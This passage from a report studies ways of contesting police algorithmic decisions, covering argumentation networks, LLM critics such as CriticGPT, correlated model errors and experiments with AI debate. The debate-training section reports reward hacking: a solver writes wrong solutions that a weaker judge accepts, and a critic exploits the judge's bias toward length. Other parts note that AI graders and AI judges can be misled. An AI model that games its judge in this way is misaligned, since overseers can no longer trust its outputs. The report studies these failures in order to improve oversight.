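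Abebe and colleagues recognise that the defence could go too far, for example by testing the program only on an input already known to make it fail. The prosecution could ask a judge to exclude irrelevant tests, but the proposal includes no method for settling disputes over which inputs are relevant. Such disputes seem likely. In the Potsdam case, each side could have defended a different threshold, contributor ratio and set of laboratory data as the fairest match to the fingernail sample.

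The proposal was conceptual and included no test on a real product. Abebe and colleagues suggest that researchers reduce the work for each defence team by building ready-made testing tools and writing general affidavits about known weaknesses, which lawyers could file in many cases. They also want public defenders' offices to employ technical staff, as the Legal Aid Society in New York does in its digital forensics unit. Obstacles that Jin and Salehi documented, such as vendor secrecy and a shortage of independent experts, would still hinder this kind of testing.

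## Building a critic that argues in words

A counter-model gives the adjudicator a second score, which may be hard to act on by itself. *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, a paper on methods for explaining models, suggests that doctors or financial analysts would hardly consider an algorithm's second opinion without a supporting argument or some measure of how far to trust it. A critic supplies the argument, and its builder can write explicit rules about which arguments defeat which, or use a language model to look for faults in the police tool's output.

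### Arguments as a network

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network. Each node is an argument, and each link shows that one argument attacks or supports another. A rule then settles which arguments stand. One common rule has three steps:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument that has no attackers left, and repeat until nothing changes.

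Suppose a police force uses a points system to decide who gets a warning visit. Two recent gun arrests count for three points, and a gunshot wound in the past year counts for two. Officers visit anyone with at least four points, and one man has five.

| | Argument | Link |
|---|---|---|
| F | Police should visit him | |
| A | Police arrested him twice for gun offences (3 points) | Supports F |
| B | Someone shot him last year (2 points) | Supports F |
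| C | Courts acquitted him both times, so the arrests should not count | Attacks A |

The critic contributes C. Nothing attacks C, so it stands and A falls. B survives, but two points are too few for a visit, so F falls as well. The police could reply with D, the argument that the court records in C belong to another man of the same name. D would defeat C and restore A, and the man would have five points again.

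If the force's policy treated either reason as enough for a visit, defeating A would not prevent the visit, because B would still support F. The builder therefore has to know how the reasons combine as well as what they are. Even if the visit was still justified under the policy, the adjudicator would learn that the only remaining reason for it was that someone had shot the man, which is a better reason to protect him than to warn him.

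Leofante and colleagues argue that this method suits contestable AI because the same network can explain a decision, hold the objections to it and show what to revise when an objection succeeds. They criticise the usual explanation tools for giving one answer, allowing no follow-up questions and not revealing the steps that led to the output. If the applicant in their loan example took her career breaks as parental leave, a list of influential inputs would show only that the breaks counted against her. If she could see the rules, she could object that the model penalises parents, and the bank could add an exception.

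They cite a 2020 paper on explaining arguments at the Dutch national police, but their own is a position paper that tests no system. They acknowledge that combining the separate techniques into a complete system will take considerable engineering, including writing programs that can process very large networks of arguments.

### Algocate and the missing rulebook

Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate (2021) is an interactive tool that produces evidence for and against a decision by referring to norms, the standards the decision is supposed to meet. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider the idea sound but difficult to put into practice, because someone would have to express all the norms for a decision in formal logic and rank the arguments by strength.

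The warning visit example used three numbers in place of that work. A real force would have to write down whether dropped charges count, how old an arrest can be, and which reason prevails when a person is both a victim and a suspect. Many policies leave such questions to an officer's judgement, which gives a formal critic no written rule to check the decision against.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that lets the parties fill in some of this during the dispute. The design treats the AI system and the organisation using it as a single black box, visible only through its inputs and outputs, and checks each output against norms the parties have agreed on. An explanation isn't enough to pass this check. A bank that says it considered an applicant's age has explained its refusal, but it still has to show that its policy and the law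 allowed it to consider age.

The check is a dialogue in which a representative of the system and the affected person take turns. Dignum and colleagues illustrate the moves with a youth loan. The representative first claims, without giving a reason, that the bank should reject the application. The applicant can answer with the opposite claim, which amounts to asking why. The representative must then give a reason, such as that the applicant is over 18. The applicant replies that unemployed people under 25 qualify, which wins if the bank's rules contain that exception. But the representative can then produce an identity card showing that the applicant is 26.

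Bare claims are the weakest arguments in this scheme, and facts read directly from the system's inputs are the strongest, although the applicant can still dispute a fact that is wrong. The context of the decision determines how the other arguments rank. The appeal succeeds if the representative runs out of strong enough arguments and fails if the applicant does.

A police critic could take the applicant's part in this exchange for every flag before officers act on it. It could use several of the argument types that Dignum and colleagues list. The critic might point out a factual error, or object that the force had counted a dropped arrest as an offence. It might also find that police had left alone someone with an identical record, but it would need access to other people's files to do that.

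The objection to Algocate also applies to this design. To automate arbitration, the institution still has to define which arguments and evidence it will admit, and somebody has to rank their strength, although the parties can also dispute the ranking. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. It refers to a prototype arbitrator from 2024 but reports no test results.

A critic that checks decisions against norms doesn't need to know how the classifier works, so a vendor's secrecy matters less. *Justifiability and AI* compares this kind of justification to review by an appeal court, because it concerns whether there are good reasons for a decision, whatever actually led to it. The police can also take advantage of this by searching for a respectable reason after the classifier has flagged someone. An adjudicator should therefore ask whether the force would have visited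 everyone to whom that reason applies.

### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose their own framework, which doesn't need a complete set of norms. They hold the decision-maker to two choices it has already made: what to predict and how much risk of error to accept. For a police classifier, these are the target and the threshold.

A flag can be wrong in two ways. It is normatively wrong if the person would never have been involved in a shooting. It is epistemically wrong if the person's true risk, given accurate values for the classifier's inputs, is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10% and people with a certain record have a true risk of 12%. A flag on one of them is probably normatively wrong, since 88% of such people will never be involved in a shooting, but it is epistemically correct. A flagged person can seldom prove a normative error,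 because the outcome lies in the future.

The framework accepts three kinds of evidence for reversing a decision. The simplest is an incorrect input. If the police have recorded an arrest that never happened, and the classifier wouldn't flag the corrected record, the police must withdraw the flag or admit that they don't trust their classifier.

The critic can also argue from predictive multiplicity. If 20 of 50 models flag a man and 30 don't, his conflict ratio is 0.4, and at least 20 of the models are wrong about him whatever the truth is. Suppose the builder drew the models at random from those that the same development process could have produced, and the police have no reason to think their own model is better than the rest. Then the chance that the police model is epistemically wrong about him is at least about 40%, assuming his recorded inputs are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues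 want the models drawn without reference to the person's data, which also stops a builder from searching for 50 models that clear a particular man.

The remaining kind, overruling evidence, is information that the classifier never receives. A student whose essay a program flags as cheating might produce earlier drafts, and a man on a list of planned visits might show that he has moved abroad. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible model with extra information makes no more mistakes on average than the best possible model without it. But the police have no model that includes the new fact, so nobody can calculate how far it should lower the score. The person has to argue for its importance, which often leads to a negotiation.

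The framework works best when both sides want the same thing, as when a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when interests conflict, as those of the police and someone on their list often will. They also set aside ethical objections, such as that training data reflect discrimination, which make up much of the argument about policing. If all 50 models learned from the same arrest records, they may agree about a man whose inputs are accurate, and neither of the first two kinds of evidence would help him. An argument network could include the objection that arrests partly measure where police patrol.

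### Training a language model to find faults

The argument-based designs need someone to turn a case file into arguments. A language model can read the file directly. A builder could have the model propose arguments and use a fixed rule to decide which ones stand, or send the model's written objections straight to the adjudicator.

OpenAI's CriticGPT shows how to train such a model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built it from GPT-4 to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. It reads a question and an answer, then comments on specific passages of the answer. Most of its training followed four steps.

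1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They were to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared and rated several critiques of the altered code, including one based on their own description.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
4. The critic learned to write critiques that the reward model would score highly.

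The inserted bugs gave contractors something definite to look for when they rated a critique. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about critiques when they had no known bug to check them against. McAleese and colleagues also estimated, by rough extrapolation, that an ordinary model would have needed about 30 times as much initial training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

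Contractors rated critiques four at a time without knowing where each had come from. They judged whether each critique caught the known bug, whether it covered every serious problem, whether it included invented or trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall. CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, the code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study faults spread over many parts of a program. A case file may contain thousands of pages, and its faults may only appear when someone compares two documents.

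Language models have improved so much since GPT-4 that CriticGPT's scores are a poor guide to what a critic could find today, but builders can still use its training method. For an evidence-search tool, they could start with case summaries that investigators have checked against the sources. Former detectives and defence lawyers would then introduce faults, for example by deleting a witness who places the suspect elsewhere or changing an acquittal to a conviction, and record each change. Many of the faults should be deletions, because people who have studied these tools are particularly worried about omissions.

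The critic should also receive documents that the summary tool did not use, such as court files. McAleese and colleagues note that in earlier research, models corrected their answers more reliably when they had extra information than when they only reread their own work.

### Real faults and invented ones

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch the bug, and the more likely it was to include trivial or invented problems. To control this, McAleese and colleagues had the program generate 28 versions of each critique and choose the one with the highest value of

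reward score + k × number of passages criticised.

A larger k favours longer critiques, which identify more real faults but also contain more invented ones. The settings McAleese and colleagues tried produced critiques that averaged two to five criticised passages. CriticGPT invented problems less often than ChatGPT but more often than human reviewers, and its rate was still quite high. Contractors who edited its critiques had a rate between those of CriticGPT and human reviewers working alone. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for their own purpose or for anyone else's.

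To measure how often a critic reports faults that aren't there, a tester needs sound summaries as well as altered ones, and must allow for how rare serious faults are in practice. The next table compares two settings of a hypothetical critic. The test uses 100 faulty and 100 sound summaries. In use, the critic reads 2,000 summaries, of which 100 are faulty.

| | Thorough setting | Cautious setting |
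|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries it objects to | 80% | 60% |
| Sound summaries it objects to | 30% | 5% |
| Correct objections in the test | 80 of 110, or 73% | 60 of 65, or 92% |
| Correct objections in use | 80 of 650, or 12% | 60 of 155, or 39% |

The thorough setting seems to perform reasonably well in the test, but in use seven of every eight objections are false. It finds 20 more faulty summaries than the cautious setting but raises 475 more false objections. That might be worthwhile if an adjudicator can dismiss a false objection in a minute, but not if each takes a day.

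The builder can make objections quicker to check by requiring each one to quote the document it relies on. A text search will then reveal any quotation that isn't in the file. A person still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the objection.

### Objections made to order

A critic told to find faults may report some whether or not they exist. CriticGPT's search method makes this almost certain, because it forces the model to start every critique by picking out a passage to criticise, so none of the versions it chooses between simply approves the answer. A police critic must be allowed to answer "no objection", and the people who rate its training examples have to reward that answer when a summary is sound.

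McAleese and colleagues came closest to measuring needless objections when they ran a version of CriticGPT without the forced search. They gave it answers from ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the second reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

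The critic therefore seems to have found real faults that people had missed. But the reviewer did not confirm a serious problem in about three-quarters of the cases where the critic objected. Even the 24% confirmation rate may be too high, since a reviewer who has just read a confident criticism may accept it too easily.

Reversing the decision is a more direct test. The tester gives the critic the same file twice, once with a decision to flag the person and once with a decision not to. If the critic objects to the flag in 90 of 100 files and to its absence in 88, the adjudicator learns almost nothing from its objections. The tester can also replace the instruction to find faults with a neutral request to assess the decision. Objections that disappear under the neutral request probably came from the original instruction.

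### Mistakes that models share

If the police tool and the critic are both language models, the critic may accept the tool's mistakes because it would have made them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

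Buying the critic from another company only modestly increases its independence from the police tool. In the larger set, a shared developer raised the rate of agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared underlying architecture by 7.6. Accuracy could matter more. In the smaller set, a shared developer added 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. One model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, with a different measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A builder who upgrades the critic may therefore get one that finds more faults overall but is less independent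 of the police tool.

These percentages don't apply directly to a flag, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. The important question for a flag is whether the models go wrong on the same cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell together exactly. The paper's possible explanations include overlapping training data and similar training from human feedback. But some of the correlation was unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

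Kim and colleagues also tested using one model to grade another. The grading models overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. A police critic could likewise accept the tool's errors and object to true statements. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of grader and model against known answers.

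A tester can compare how often a police critic misses faults that people inserted with how often it misses faults that the police tool made on its own. If the critic misses 20% of the inserted faults but 50% of the tool's, the two systems probably share blind spots, and a test with only inserted faults would make the critic look better than it is. The tool's faults might also be harder to spot, so human reviewers should look for both kinds too. If the reviewers miss about the same share of each, difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

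### Reasons the classifier never used

A critic can write a convincing objection to a reason that played no part in the decision. For example, it might object that a man's score depends on a 2019 arrest for which he was acquitted, when the classifier doesn't use arrests that old. A language model given only the case file has no information about which facts the classifier used. The builder can supply an explanation of the classifier's output, but it helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the classifier works. Leofante and colleagues add that explanations should be robust, so that two people with nearly the same record don't receive very different ones.

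If the tester has permission to query the classifier, the simplest test is to remove the 2019 arrest and run the case again. If the score doesn't change, that suggests the critic attacked the wrong reason. The tester should also remove facts in combination, because if one recent arrest is enough to produce the score, removing only one of two won't change it.

Some explanation tools, such as LIME, allow a more exact check. LIME makes small changes to a case and fits a simple weighted sum, g, to the classifier's scores on the altered versions. The tester can average the squared difference between g and the classifier's scores on these versions. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, if the inputs vary independently, a weight in an unexpected direction proves something only if this average is smaller than the variance of that input's contribution to g. If the average is 0.010 and an arrest's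 contribution has a variance of 0.004, the direction of the arrest's weight may only reflect a poor fit. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* presents LEAF, a framework for evaluating explanations of this type.

Even a faithful explanation may support a weaker objection than it seems to. Suppose LIME shows that additional arrests lower the scores of people with records like the man's, which makes little sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under the conditions above, such a result means the classifier is wrong somewhere among similar cases, but it could still be right about him. They reach much the same conclusion about counterfactual explanations and about Anchors, a tool that finds conditions under which the output rarely changes. A critic can use these results to decide where to search for a false record or a missing fact. If the builder can't query the classifier at all,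 the critic's dissent should claim only that the man's records don't meet the force's policy for a visit.

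## Testing whether people decide better after hearing the opposing case

An adjudicator may ignore an accurate dissent or be misled by a mistaken one. Researchers usually measure people's reliance on a system with two rates: overreliance, the share of its wrong outputs that people accept, and underreliance, the share of its correct outputs that they reject. A useful dissent lowers overreliance without raising underreliance by much.

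### Showing people a second model's disagreement

Reingold and colleagues used their two hotel-review classifiers to test this. Real guests wrote half of the reviews, and crowd workers who had seen only the hotel's name and website wrote the rest. In earlier research, people working alone told the two kinds of review apart at most 62% of the time. The more accurate classifier acted as the decision system. LIME, the explanation tool described earlier, picked out the words that counted most towards this classifier's prediction, and participants saw them highlighted. A dissenting explanation was the other classifier's opposite prediction, with its own highlighted words.

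The 178 participants all judged the same 20 reviews and saw the main model's prediction for each. One group saw only the prediction. Another also saw the words supporting it, and a third saw those words and the dissent. A fourth group saw words for and against the prediction, all taken from the main model. The main model was wrong about 8 of the 20 reviews.

People who saw the dissent accepted significantly fewer of these eight wrong predictions than people who saw only the supporting words. They also accepted fewer than the fourth group did, which suggests that a disagreeing model has an effect that extra information from the same model does not. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

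That last result is less reassuring than it sounds. Reingold and colleagues chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so the dissenting model was right about 8 reviews and wrong about the other 12. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, participants rejected one more correct prediction for every additional wrong one they rejected, so the dissent would have changed which mistakes they made but not how many. With about 45 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small loss of accuracy.

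The same paper describes how to produce a dissent on demand. The researchers retrained a neural network on the review in question, with the opposite label, until its prediction flipped. This worked for roughly 80% of reviews, and the retrained models were still about 88% accurate. Such a dissent might make an adjudicator think harder, but it is not evidence of a mistake, because the same method could produce one for most correct decisions too.

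A second opinion can reduce overreliance on AI even when it comes without reasons. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that classified 15 of the 20 reviews correctly. In the first of three experiments, with 428 participants, three of the four groups also saw another person's answer. These answers agreed with the model about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

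All three groups that received second opinions accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers and rejected more of its correct ones than the group without them, but none was significantly more accurate. When the second opinion disagreed with the model, participants became less likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have treated disagreement as a general reason for doubt, without working out which side had the better case.

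In the second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI model. The stated source made no detectable difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions, so adding a dissent to every decision can make people worse at the task.

In the third experiment, with 336 people, two of the three groups could request a second opinion. Among those who asked at least once, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the model. This result is weaker evidence than the others because people who ask for advice may differ from people who don't.

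Lu and colleagues report that the median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds. Each of the 20 reviews was at least 280 words long, so most participants can't have read them all in full. An adjudicator who reads the file might make better use of a dissent, but one with a hundred flags to clear in a morning might behave much like these participants.

### A devil's advocate in the group

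Police often make decisions in groups, for instance when a panel approves a list of home visits. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested an LLM critic on a group task close to policing. The 350 participants, in 120 groups of two or three, read profiles from the COMPAS data and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They first predicted individually, then saw an AI model's prediction, discussed the case and voted.

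To imitate how police patrols can distort the data a model learns from, the researchers had trained the AI model on a biased sample that left out black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences. Its accuracy was 66% overall but only 48% for the excluded group.

A language model, GPT-3.5, played devil's advocate in four of the five conditions. It argued against either the AI model's prediction or the group's majority view. In each case it either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined the discussion and replied to what people wrote.

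Of the four versions tested, only the one that took part in the discussion and argued against the AI model significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 on a standardised scale (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because testing four versions makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. No version significantly reduced the groups' acceptance of wrong predictions.

The improvement also came mainly in cases where the defendant resembled those in the training data, so the critic helped least where the model was weakest. The critic received the defendant's profile and the model's prediction but no information about how the model had been trained. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this information might help groups recognise unfamiliar cases. A police critic could receive a list of the kinds of people and places the classifier has little data on.

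The groups that made the best predictions had a devil's advocate, but they thought they had done worst. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. A police force that used a satisfaction survey to judge its counter-model could easily discard the version that worked.

Rank may limit a critic's influence in a group. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a language model acting as devil's advocate in groups whose members had unequal power. One junior participant felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another saw little point in the extra effort if the outcome stayed the same. The effect on decisions was subtle. In a police setting, a junior officer may find it easier to speak after a critic has objected, but the senior officer can still make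 the same decision.

### Why a debate might favour the truth

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and developers reward whichever model wins. The proposal depends on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer needs other false statements to support it, and the opponent can attack the one that is easiest to expose.

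Suppose a bank record contains 1,024 payments totalling $48,000, and one debater falsely claims they total $50,000. The judge has no time to add them up. The opponent asks the debater for the totals of the first and second halves. If the two figures add up to $50,000, at least one must be false, so the opponent picks a half with a false total and asks for its two halves in turn. After ten rounds the dispute concerns a single payment, which the judge can read. The dishonest debater has to defend a false figure at every step, while the honest opponent only has to know where the error is.

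Debate works because the dispute can be divided into parts that a judge can check. The honest debater must also be able to locate the flaw. In what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater makes a case so tangled that the opponent can't show the judge which step is wrong. The judge's mistakes matter too, since debaters rewarded for winning will learn to exploit any consistent bias.

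A disagreement over whether a police file contains an acquittal meets these conditions, because it ends with a document the adjudicator can check. Two models could also debate the quality of the evidence that a man will take part in a shooting next year, but that disagreement doesn't meet the conditions, because the adjudicator would have no way to check the answer at the end.

### Debates before human judges

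The first experiments were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text more accurately. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, but only when the debaters were people and not GPT-4.

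In studies from 2024, the benefit of debate depended on what the judge could see. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges who could not see the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent benefits when judges had the same information as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. Such help would still be useful to an adjudicator who has not read a case file of several thousand pages.

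Newer experiments compare people's answers before and after a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether home-made masks block particles less well than surgical ones. They questioned two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides in 448 sessions, and a single copy, which argued for the correct answer about half the time, in another 448. Each session lasted around 11 minutes.

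Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words. Each participant judged only one debate or consultation, so earlier cases could not affect their judgment. The table shows the share of correct answers in each of the two studies.

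| Study | What judges heard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both studies favour debate over a single adviser, although the gain in the newer study may look larger than it is. The debate group in that study started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room to improve, and was still wrong more than 40% of the time afterwards.

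Rahman and colleagues also show that a lone adviser can often mislead a judge. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the correct answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. About half of those judgments ended up wrong. In the 83 sessions where the judge began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the correct one, about three-quarters ended up correct. Judges were more likely to follow an adviser who was right, but confident arguments for the wrong answer still persuaded them far too often.

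A police classifier that presents its reasons unopposed is in the same position as the adviser, and so is a critic that presents only its objections. An adjudicator should therefore see the reasons for and against the flag side by side, and the police tool or a person defending it should be able to answer the critic.

Debate also left people with a better sense of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, so people's stated confidence after hearing a single adviser was more misleading than a constant 50% would have been.

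People's prior beliefs may affect how much they benefit from hearing the opposing case. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could have been due to chance. Officers who trust a police tool and officers who dislike it might also react differently to the same dissent.

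Accuracy was highest when Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several people who had seen the same debate. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. Letting participants discuss the case after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. If a police panel reviews a dissent, its members should record their votes before anyone discusses the case.

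### When the judge believes the wrong side

A police force might want an AI model as the adjudicator because it could review every flag in seconds. Carro and colleagues also ran their debates before AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

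They also built panels of seven AI judges and told some to start from a correct belief and others from a false one. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time during the discussion and a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The falsehood may have spread more easily because the identical judges held it more stubbornly, and the discussion was not a contest between two trained debaters, so this result does not refute the 2018 argument. It does count against using several copies of one model as judges.

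Elasky and colleagues found that a critic sometimes helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judges did better with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct ones they rejected stayed about the same.

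In the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues use the finding to propose a sensible audit before deployment, which checks whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will verify its claims. They also found that one critique gave most of the benefit and that further replies added no measurable improvement. A police critic could therefore submit one written objection, which would save the adjudicator time.

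The audit would need repeating if developers kept training the critic to persuade. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic that argued the solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange, and its verdicts provided the rewards. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not decline as training continued.

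In preliminary runs, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem. Limiting the critic to 150 words stopped this but also prevented some useful explanations. The builder of a police critic should reward it for an adjudicator's reversal only when independent evidence shows that the reversal was right.

### How far the results carry over to police decisions

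The experiments used a very different mix of right and wrong outputs from the one a police force would face. Suppose a dissent lowers overreliance from 60% to 50% and raises underreliance from 20% to 30%. In a test like the film-review study, with 15 correct outputs and 5 wrong ones, people would make 7 mistakes on average instead of 6. With the invented classifier's 120 correct flags and 490 false ones, the same change would reduce mistakes from 318 to 281.

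So a dissent that made people less accurate in the laboratory could make them more accurate at reviewing police flags. They would make fewer mistakes overall because they would accept 49 fewer false flags, but they would also reject 12 more correct ones. If rejecting a correct flag is nine times as bad as accepting a false one, as in the earlier example of home visits, total harm would rise from 510 units to 569. We therefore can't tell whether the dissent is worth having from accuracy in these experiments or on police flags.

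For most of the tasks, the researchers also knew the correct answer, such as who had written each hotel review or which solution to a mathematics problem was right. Police can sometimes learn whether a face match was right, but they may never find out what would have happened without a warning visit. Chiang and colleagues had records of their defendants' outcomes, but the label bias described earlier may affect those records.

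The studies also differ from police work in how much time people have to decide. Judges in the COVID-19 study could spend 11 minutes on a claim and question both sides. Officers could reasonably do the same for a face match or a planned visit, but they could not for a gunshot alert. The film-review participants worked quickly, but by choice, and they risked losing at most a one-dollar bonus.

Participants also did not answer to an organisation that preferred one outcome. An officer may have to explain why someone was shot after rejecting a correct flag, but may never hear about a needless visit they approved. A detective under pressure to make an arrest has a reason to dismiss a dissent that participants in the laboratory did not have. The experiments cannot show whether these incentives would cancel the reduction in overreliance or whether the dissent would give a reluctant officer a respectable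 reason to wait.

### A trial for a police force

Face matches are a good subject for a first trial because researchers can know who is in a photograph. They could recruit volunteers, photograph them in poor light and at awkward angles, and run the pictures through the force's own software against a test database. They could add closed cases in which evidence unconnected with the face search established who the person was. Each file would contain the original photograph, the candidate that the software or an officer selected, and the reasons for that choice.

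The participants should be the supervisors who would normally decide whether a candidate goes into a photo array. The researchers would randomly assign each of them to one of three arms:

1. The file alone.
2. The file with a written instruction to look for reasons why the match might be wrong.
3. The file with the counter-model's or critic's dissent, or a statement that it has no objection.

The second arm shows whether the dissent has more effect than a simple reminder to be careful. The trial assigns supervisors rather than files to the arms because a supervisor who sees dissents in some files may become more suspicious of the rest. Supervisors in all three arms should review the same files, under the time limit the force uses in practice. To imitate pressure from above, half of the files, chosen at random for each supervisor, would include a note that a senior officer regards the candidate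 as the main suspect.

The main measures are overreliance, the share of wrong candidates that supervisors approve, and underreliance, the share of correct candidates they reject. The researchers and the force should agree before the trial on how many wrong approvals are as bad as one wrong rejection. They should also record the time taken and each supervisor's confidence, and report results separately by the candidate's race and sex.

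An ordinary sample-size calculation gives an idea of the scale. Having an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 50% takes about 385 decisions on wrong candidates in each arm. Showing that underreliance has not risen from 20% by more than five points takes about 790 decisions on correct ones. These figures assume that all decisions are independent, but one supervisor's decisions tend to resemble each other. The researchers must therefore multiply them by

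1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of such decisions each supervisor makes and ρ measures the resemblance. With 20 wrong and 40 correct candidates per supervisor and ρ = 0.05, the multipliers are 1.95 and 2.95. The trial then needs about 60 supervisors in each arm, or 180 in all, so several forces would probably have to take part. Because two-thirds of the test candidates are correct, the researchers would have to recalculate total harm for the proportion that the force sees in practice.

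The forces should publish in advance which results would count against the check. One is that the dissent reduces overreliance no more than the written instruction does, in which case the force can use the instruction. Another is that total harm rises because supervisors reject too many correct candidates. A third is that mistaken dissents lead supervisors to reject correct candidates as often as sound dissents lead them to reject wrong ones, which would mean supervisors were reacting to the presence of an objection rather than its content. The researchers can measure this last effect by comparing how often supervisors approve the same file with and without its dissent.

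The check would also fail the test if it worked only on files without the senior officer's note, since the pressure in a real investigation may be greater than the pressure a note creates. If it passed, the forces could introduce it in one unit after another, in random order, and compare units that had it with units still waiting. They would seldom know the right answer in live cases, but they could count how many candidates supervisors dropped before the photo array and how often later evidence cleared or confirmed the ones supervisors kept. If supervisors overrode nearly every dissent in live cases, including the kinds that had persuaded them in the test, the forces should stop using the check, or change it and test it again.

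## AI tools already used to contest decisions

American patients already use AI to challenge their health insurers, and defence lawyers use it to find weaknesses in police evidence. The insurance tools are critics, because they write the objection themselves and send it to someone who can reverse the decision. The lawyers' tools mostly find material for the lawyer, who decides what to argue from it.

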